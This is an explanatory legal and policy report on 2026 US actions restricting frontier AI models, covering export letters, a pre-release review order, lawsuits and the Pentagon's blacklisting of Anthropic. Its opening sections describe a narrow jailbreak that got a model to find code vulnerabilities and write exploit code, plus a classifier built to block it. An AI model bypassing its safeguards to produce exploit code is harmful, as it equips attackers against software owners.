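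Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had watched a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and that probably no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one specific thing. If the government recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, it would stop nearly all new releases.

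By June 30 Anthropic had studied Amazon's report and repeated the work on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could write it too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

If these tests are right, they are a strong argument against a restriction aimed at foreign spies. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so Chinese military intelligence could have had the same help without Anthropic. But Anthropic ran the tests, and the government has not published its own evidence. Because of the exploit code, Anthropic's later account is also a little closer to Sacks's than its first account was. Officials may have worried less about what Amazon had already found than about what else the method might make possible, because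 only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

Although Anthropic says Amazon's technique was not dangerous, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The jailbreak does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to chosen partners. A concern about China might explain it. Semafor reported that American officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials routinely handle that kind of problem under export law, and a letter naming the company would have been enough. Some observers suspected a political motive, since Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court and Defense Secretary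 Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter.

### The two provisions in the letter

Several export regulations let BIS send an "is informed" letter to require a license for transactions that would otherwise need none, when it sees a risk in them. The letters about chips for China concerned particular buyers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security, and Commerce often followed them with a public rule. Lutnick's letter covered two products and almost every buyer outside the United States.

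Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations as his authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology, but only if the government has already identified that technology through the section's process of interagency review and public comment. Subsection (b)(1) gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control, which sounds like exactly what Lutnick did. An interim control saves Commerce the time it would take to write a regulation, but nothing in the section suggests that Commerce may also skip the identification.

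BIS asked for comments on AI as a broad category in 2018, but asking whether a technology might qualify does not establish that it does. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 raised the same problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass it. They also asked whether Commerce relied on a different part of ECRA, section 4813(a)(15), which lets it set up ways of telling individual companies that they need a license. That would be a better answer to the procedural objection, because it does not depend on identifying an emerging technology. But section 4813(a)(15) is a power to give notice, and it does little to define which transactions Commerce may restrict.

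BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the agency require a license if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military intelligence users or uses in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or one of a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran. The users are intelligence and reconnaissance units of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a different rule. The uses include developing, operating or repairing weapons and other military equipment in support of those units.

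Lutnick's best argument for applying the rule beyond these countries is that it also covers diversion, when an item goes to an innocent buyer and ends up with a forbidden one. A Russian officer could open an account through a front company in Cyprus. If Anthropic could not tell him apart from an ordinary Cypriot customer, every foreign account carried some risk. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

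The diversion argument is also hard to limit to foreign customers. As the R Street Institute points out, an American could put questions to Fable 5 and forward the answers to a foreigner. If the mere possibility of diversion justifies cutting off every customer in Cyprus, it also justifies cutting off every customer in Ohio, which an export rule cannot do. BIS also reviews applications under the rule with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale to the GRU but very little for a sale to a Canadian law firm.

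Citing both provisions does not solve the problem. Section 4817 can apply worldwide, but Commerce does not seem to have followed the process that section requires. Section 744.22 requires no such process, but it concerns the military intelligence services of a short list of countries.

### Did Anthropic export anything?

Both provisions apply only if there is an export or a later transfer abroad. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner, as well as deemed exports to foreigners inside the country. A deemed export requires a release, which happens when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when someone passes the technology on in speech or writing. Whether there is an export may differ for the model's weights, its answers, and its use over a network.

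Export rules are easiest to apply to the weights. Anthropic exports them if it copies them to a server in Dublin, and it probably makes a deemed export if it gives a foreign engineer in San Francisco access to the files. But customers never receive the weights, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

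Anthropic might even have disputed the part about its staff. The definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code", the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. Weights are similar in that a computer uses them and nobody can read them. If they count as object code, Anthropic could give them to a foreign employee in California without a license, though it would still need one to send them abroad. BIS had addressed this question in the AI Diffusion Rule, which listed weights as a kind of technology. That listing was still formally in force in June 2026, although Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat it as gone. Lutnick did not cite the listing, perhaps because BIS had been telling companies for a year that it would not enforce it.

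The regulations define technology as information required to develop, make or use certain items. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet this definition, such as instructions for a cyberattack that uses controlled software. A foreigner who reads such an answer has clearly received it, so it has been released. But Fable 5's answers about recipes and rental contracts would fall outside the regulations, as would any answer that only repeats published information. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick never identified the controlled items that the two models were supposed to be required for.

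Authority over some of a model's answers could justify an order to block those answers, which Anthropic's classifiers were already trying to do. It could justify banning the whole model only as a precaution, if the classifiers did not work well enough. Rozenshtein recognizes that Commerce would need this argument. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Lutnick restricted use of the models over a network, so his letter depended on treating that use as an export. BIS's 2014 opinion on online software counts against that. The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Exchanging text with Fable 5 does not reveal its technology either. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 suggests that most members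 thought Commerce did not yet have the power to restrict such use.

Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have copied abilities from its models this way. A customer who succeeds ends up with something like the technology. The essay answers that a skilled programmer can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat handing over object code in the United States as a deemed export. A simpler answer is that a rule against distillation could limit how many questions a customer may ask without stopping a Canadian programmer from asking one.

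Export rules also do not apply to published software, and the essay calls this exception a plausible defense for Anthropic, even though Anthropic has never published the weights. Use of the model counts as an export only if users receive the model by using it. But Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so if they received the model, that looks a lot like publication. Commerce would have to argue that customers got enough of the model for an export but too little for publication, or that Anthropic's terms of service restricted what they could pass on. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

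Rozenshtein called the authority plausible because export law already covers intangible technology, foreigners inside the country and orders sent by private letter, which gave Commerce a real framework. But his view is closer to the essay's doubts than it seems. He also wrote that it is "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export, and his argument about dangerous answers would support a much narrower letter than the one Lutnick sent. The essay's doubts seem better founded when the order is a ban on all foreign use.

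### Would emergency powers have worked better?

President Trump could have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) instead. It covers more than exports, so nobody would have had to decide whether a chatbot conversation counts as one. The emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity might have served as a basis, since Lutnick's concern was foreign hacking. The Treasury, which runs most IEEPA sanctions, has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter, but Trump could have written the restriction into an order.

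The greater obstacle is IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials", known as the Berman Amendment, which protects trade in books, films, news reports and similar materials in any format. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the letter, argued in its complaint that Fable 5 qualifies. That argument is easier to make for Fable 5's answers, which are mostly text, than for the model itself.

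The government could reply that a model is a tool for producing text on request. The Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only materials that already exist, and an answer from Fable 5 does not exist until someone asks for it. A court might reject this limit as another of the narrow readings that Congress objected to in 1994. But it is hard to predict how a judge would apply an exemption written for books and films to a system that can also write and run computer code.

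The Harvard Law Review essay treats the exemption as a reason to prefer export law, which it says has no such limit. This overlooks a clause in the same section that Lutnick cited. Under section 4817(b)(4), the Secretary "may not control under this subsection" any technology that IEEPA's exemptions describe. If Fable 5 is informational material, Commerce could not use its power over emerging technology either, and Lutnick would be left with the rule on military intelligence. (It is uncertain how much remains of the exemption's exception for exports controlled under the 1979 export act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018.)

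The clause might give a challenger the specific and mandatory limit that an ultra vires claim requires. "May not" is certainly mandatory, but a challenger would have more trouble showing that the limit clearly applies, because no court has decided whether a language model is informational material.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It complied on the first evening, called the letter a misunderstanding and negotiated. It also agreed with part of what the government wanted. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment. Anthropic objected that Commerce had acted without a statutory process or published technical evidence.

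Legion, a San Jose company that sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers, sued on June 23 in the federal trial court in Washington. Its staff in Canada were software developers who could not do their jobs without Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that AI moves so fast that a company cannot catch up after a shutdown. It had a legal reason to use such strong terms, since a judge will normally suspend a government order before trial only if waiting would cause harm that a later ruling cannot repair.

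Legion would probably have had its best chance with the specific commands in section 4817 on identifying technologies and on informational materials. Under the ultra vires test, it would have been harder to win on whether remote use is an export, which is the question that matters most to the industry.

The case ended without a ruling because Lutnick withdrew the letter a week after Legion sued. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion had useful evidence for arguing that the case should continue, since Lutnick had reserved in writing the right to restore the restriction.

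Courts will struggle to review any order that is in effect so briefly. The government normally has 60 days to answer a lawsuit, more than three times as long as the letter was in effect. Judges can move faster in an emergency, but even the steel seizure case took nearly eight weeks to reach a final decision.

### Kessler's testimony

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the letter at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, S&P Global (2026) reported.

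This fairly describes the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS send a letter and mentions no other department. It does not fit section 4817, under which interim controls apply to technology that several departments have helped identify. Kessler's answer makes sense only if Commerce can defend the letter without section 4817, and in that case Commerce needs the military-intelligence rule to justify a ban on every foreigner.

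When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

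His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company says CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might have thought the safeguards were strong and still found the remaining risk too high, or it might have changed its mind during the talks. The public has only Anthropic's description of CAISI's opinion and Kessler's description of CAISI's role.

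Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. The June 18 letter from the House had raised a related concern, asking whether other models on the market had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard.

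### What Commerce can build on

The June letter has almost no value as a legal precedent. No court approved Commerce's reading of "export", and one short-lived letter does not establish a practice. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the letter within a week. BIS left its older opinions on cloud computing on its website, according to Mayer Brown, so the agency now has two positions that are hard to reconcile. Its November rule on rented computing does not depend on treating remote use as an export, which may mean its lawyers wanted a safer legal basis.

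Mayer Brown says the letter can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad reading would let BIS require a license from any American company whose foreign customers or staff use an AI system over a network. Under the narrow one, BIS acted against two models because of their hacking abilities. The narrow reading fits the facts better, because Commerce dropped the restriction after Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report and promised to cooperate. But the letter was worded broadly, and Commerce has never disowned that wording.

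Commerce could impose similar controls through a more regular process. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on its control list for technologies it has not yet classified. BIS would have to describe the technical features that make a model dangerous, and the entry would apply to every developer whose model has them. This would answer Meeks's complaint and part of the House members' letter. It would not settle whether remote use is an export, because listing a model does not change what a customer receives.

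In practice, the government got more from the letter than it might have from a court. Commerce shut down two commercial products in an evening and got promises about future releases that no statute required. If Anthropic breaks those promises, Commerce can send another letter, and Anthropic would again have to choose between complying at once and risking criminal penalties while it argues about the law.

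The order worked because Anthropic controlled the models. Forrest notes that action after a release may fail with open models, whose weights anyone can download. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on June 9, people around the world could have copied them by June 12. Shutting down Anthropic's service would not have affected those copies, and publication would probably have taken the weights outside the export rules.

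## Voluntary review of models before release

Officials cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, so they have a strong reason to examine the model before release. No statute lets them require such a review. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump therefore asked developers to take part voluntarily.

### The process in the order

Trump cited no particular statute for the order, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". He hardly needed one, because the order instructs federal agencies and merely invites companies to cooperate. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to set up the process. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security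 Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The process works as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. They share the results with developers "as appropriate".
2. The director of the NSA determines when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. A developer can ask about a model it is still building.
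3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order puts no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

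The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a liberal think tank, calls the later letter to Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order. The letter contradicted the order's spirit, but the clause limits only what that one section authorizes. Another part of the order preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, and Commerce claimed to be using one of those powers. A developer also could not have enforced the clause in court, because the order ends with a standard statement that it creates no rights against the government.

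An earlier draft asked for more than the final order did. In May, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described leaked accounts of a 90-day access period, which some in the industry had wanted cut to 14 days. Trump planned to sign the order that month but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the three agencies must consult. He takes part through his department's standards institute, but also oversees BIS and its export controls.

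### The GPT-5.6 preview

In late June, before the agencies had finished the process, the offices of the National Cyber Director and of the science adviser asked OpenAI to release its three GPT-5.6 models first to a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the "Mythos-like" capability of Sol, the most capable of the three models.

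OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limited release was happening "instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

It is not entirely clear who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it just told officials their names. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear each customer, and that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. If OpenAI would have dropped a company after negative feedback, the government had a veto in practice.

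OpenAI's tests of Sol gave some support for caution. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell below the "Critical" level in its own safety policy. It released the model in phases partly because, it wrote, such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. But it objected to this kind of government process becoming the "long-term default", saying the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

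On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (quoted by the Center for American Progress). No law required OpenAI to wait for the administration's approval.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Gold Eagle would also have the White House approve which companies could use new models early. The report relied on anonymous sources, and a White House official denied it, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Trump's order assigns the clearinghouse only work on software vulnerabilities, so if the sources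 were right, Gold Eagle had gone beyond the order.

The agencies finished the framework for frontier models in early August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large developers had seen the framework, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to release the text, and several senators wrote to ask about it.

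This secrecy makes it hard to tell how officials have treated models since GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, might have provided some evidence, but it abruptly stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* says former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the center's findings, though others think the closer connection might bring it more money. The center has had no permanent director since its last one resigned, and its budget is $10 million a year.

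### Is this a license?

A developer can ignore Trump's order and release a frontier model without breaking the law, whereas a licensing law would make it illegal to release a product without permission. This is the main argument for taking the word "voluntary" seriously. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that major developers might decline to take part, which would leave gaps in the government's coverage.

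The counterargument is that a developer has seen what may happen if it refuses. At the House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government had authority to compel the next developer to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, did not name any authority. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process, S&P Global reported. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

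How much Kessler's warning matters depends on how a developer distributes its model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access over a network to customers around the world and would lose a large part of their business if BIS cut off foreign access, so for them the review works much like a license. A developer that publishes its model's weights has less to fear once they are out, because this kind of release is the hardest to undo and largely beyond BIS's reach.

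An informal license can also be worse for the applicant than a formal one. The GPT-5.6 process had no firm deadline and no prompt court review, the same defects that Judge Fletcher found in the encryption rules. It also had no published criteria and produced no formal decision that OpenAI could appeal. The Center for American Progress imagines a President secretly naming one party's national committee, but not the other's, a trusted partner before an election. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

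### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may try to persuade a company to do something they could not order it to do, but they may not get around the First Amendment by threatening the company until it agrees. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution. It also gave the lists to the police, and an officer would visit to ask what a distributor had done about them. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and their publishers sued. The Court ruled eight to one for the publishers because the notices contained "thinly veiled threats" and worked as a system of censorship.

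In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the justices unanimously restated the test. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, could be "reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" intended to punish or suppress speech. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easier on an insurance market's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court allowed the lawsuit to continue. Lower courts had considered the official's words and tone, her or his power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The justices found these factors useful but treated none as decisive.

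*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, concerned officials who had urged social media companies to remove false claims about COVID-19 and elections. Two states and five users sued. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the removals they complained about or was likely to cause more. The companies had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

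Under these cases, a claim that the government coerced OpenAI over GPT-5.6 would have some support:

- **Words and tone.** This part of the claim is weak. The public accounts describe a request and mention no threat, and OpenAI called its participation voluntary.
- **Power over the company.** The two White House offices that made the request cannot punish OpenAI. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can, and he spoke with Altman about the model two days before the preview. Axios reported that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Lutnick had written to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, and both of its models were still offline.
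- **OpenAI's perception.** OpenAI was "not happy" about the process, according to a source in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. That shows reluctance, which is not the same as fear. A source also told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so it may have agreed to limits for other reasons.
- **Stated consequences.** Nobody is known to have mentioned any to OpenAI. Kessler did so publicly in July, too late to have influenced the preview. His statement would be much more useful to the next developer that receives a request. The government would answer that he was only describing BIS's legal powers, but he was describing them as what BIS could use on companies that did not follow a voluntary process.

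The larger difficulty is that all three cases are about speech. The Rhode Island commission objected to what the books said, and the NRA alleged that Vullo wanted to punish its views. The White House was worried about what people could do with Sol, not about opinions it might express. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that offering a model over a network is speech, and that officials were trying to suppress that speech rather than prevent hacking. The claim might survive its earliest stage, when a plaintiff only has to allege plausible facts, but OpenAI would probably lose on the public evidence. If the release were not speech, OpenAI could still argue that no statute allowed officials to demand a delay, but these cases would do little to support that argument.

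### Why a company that agrees rarely sues

OpenAI had little to gain from a lawsuit. The administration cleared the broad launch after twelve days, sooner than a court was likely to reach a decision, and the case might then have been moot. OpenAI had also given its own safety reasons for a phased release, which the government could have used in its defense. And a request may not count as final agency action, because it does not formally change anyone's legal duties.

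A developer also has to consider that the same officials will review its next model and that some of their departments are customers. OpenAI supplies AI services to the Defense Department for classified systems. Cooperation may also bring an advantage, since a company that has read the secret framework can prepare for it while a smaller competitor has to guess what it requires. Stan's title makes the same point. A large developer might therefore prefer a private arrangement with officials to a public rule that every competitor could learn to satisfy.

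Other people can sue, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books* after the distributor complied. A business left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could prove cause more easily than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because OpenAI publicly said it had limited access at the government's request. But after the July launch, the business would have to show it was likely to lose access again. If it sought damages, officials could claim immunity. In 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, even though the Supreme Court had found the NRA's claim plausible a year earlier.

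### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to hire an outside auditor, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Accord is voluntary and only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

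The Accord regulates how a company supervises itself, while the June order concerns what the government sees before a release. The auditor works for the company and reports to its board. If a company fires its auditor and releases a model anyway, the Accord gives the government no power to stop it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and might argue that a broken public promise was deceptive, but this would be an indirect way to enforce a safety pledge.

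CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies set on December 3. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" for their board committees to meet by the same date.

The Accord also creates an antitrust risk for the companies, because it commits them to meet regularly and set standards, and competitors can break the law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. White House approval would not be a reliable defense. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not escape antitrust law by showing that federal officials had known of their scheme and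 tacitly approved it, because Congress had specified how companies could get immunity.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force is supposed to coordinate federal policy and write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It has no regulatory power of its own, so to make a company do something, a member has to use a power that their agency already has. One vice chair, for example, heads the Federal Trade Commission. The Justice Department set up a separate task force to coordinate its AI cases and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*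 (2026) explains. Its prosecutors can enforce existing laws, such as those against hacking, but those laws do not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

Clayton's group has 120 days to finish its report, so it is due around February 1, 2027, though the group's charter allows an extension. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the charter, says the group will leave most risk management to industry and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response to incidents "under existing authorities". If the group keeps to those terms, it will look for more uses of current statutes and leave open whether Congress should give someone the power to approve or stop a release.

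## Contracts and grants used as leverage: the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the order against state AI laws

A President who cannot order a developer to change its product can refuse to buy it, and he can try to withhold federal money from a state whose AI laws he dislikes. The Trump administration did both between December 2025 and March 2026. Both actions depended on rules and money that come from Congress.

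### The vaccine mandate for contractors

The main statute on federal purchasing is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 (the Procurement Act). Its purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services, and it lets the President set the policies he considers necessary for that. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit allowed President Carter to require large contractors to follow his guidelines on wages and prices. The court required only a close connection between the order and cheaper or better purchasing.

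In September 2021 President Biden used the act to require that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish their work sooner and at lower cost.

Three federal appeals courts ruled against the mandate. The Eleventh Circuit held in August 2022 that the President may direct how agencies use the purchasing powers Congress has given them, but that Congress had not given any agency the power to impose a general vaccine requirement. The Fifth Circuit agreed that December. In January 2023 the Sixth Circuit added that the act is about the efficiency of the government's own purchasing. The administration's reading would have let a President order almost anything that might make a contractor's staff more productive. The Ninth Circuit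 upheld the mandate in April 2023 but withdrew that decision after Biden revoked the order in May.

The Supreme Court never ruled on the contractor mandate, and appeals courts have since split over whether the same act lets a President set a minimum wage for contractors. Still, a condition on the product or its price is fairly safe legally, while one on the rest of a supplier's business is much less so. The Defense Department made both kinds of demands in its dispute with Anthropic.

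### Two forbidden uses

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with its own usage policy. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without human control.

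The department does not seem to have objected to either prohibition at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, though, the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar language in the department's AI contracts.

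Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

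The President's power under the DPA to put defense orders first does not clearly let him rewrite the terms of sale. Commerce Department rules allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the customer will not accept its regular terms, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government might have replied that the policy was a special arrangement for one customer, or relied on the President's separate power to allocate services and facilities. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend because it would have demanded a product Anthropic had never sold.

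Hegseth did not use the DPA. On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements.

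### Two statutes against sabotage

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received them the next day. They relied on two procurement statutes:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
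| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result by the end of September 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. The law lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems without the notice and hearing that a contractor normally gets. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures would not work, and explain to congressional committees which measures he considered. The law does not let him exclude a company from other agencies' work, or stop a contractor from dealing with that company on unrelated business.

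Hegseth justified the designation with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### The ruling in San Francisco

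Judge Rita Lin blocked the three actions on March 26 while the case continued, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

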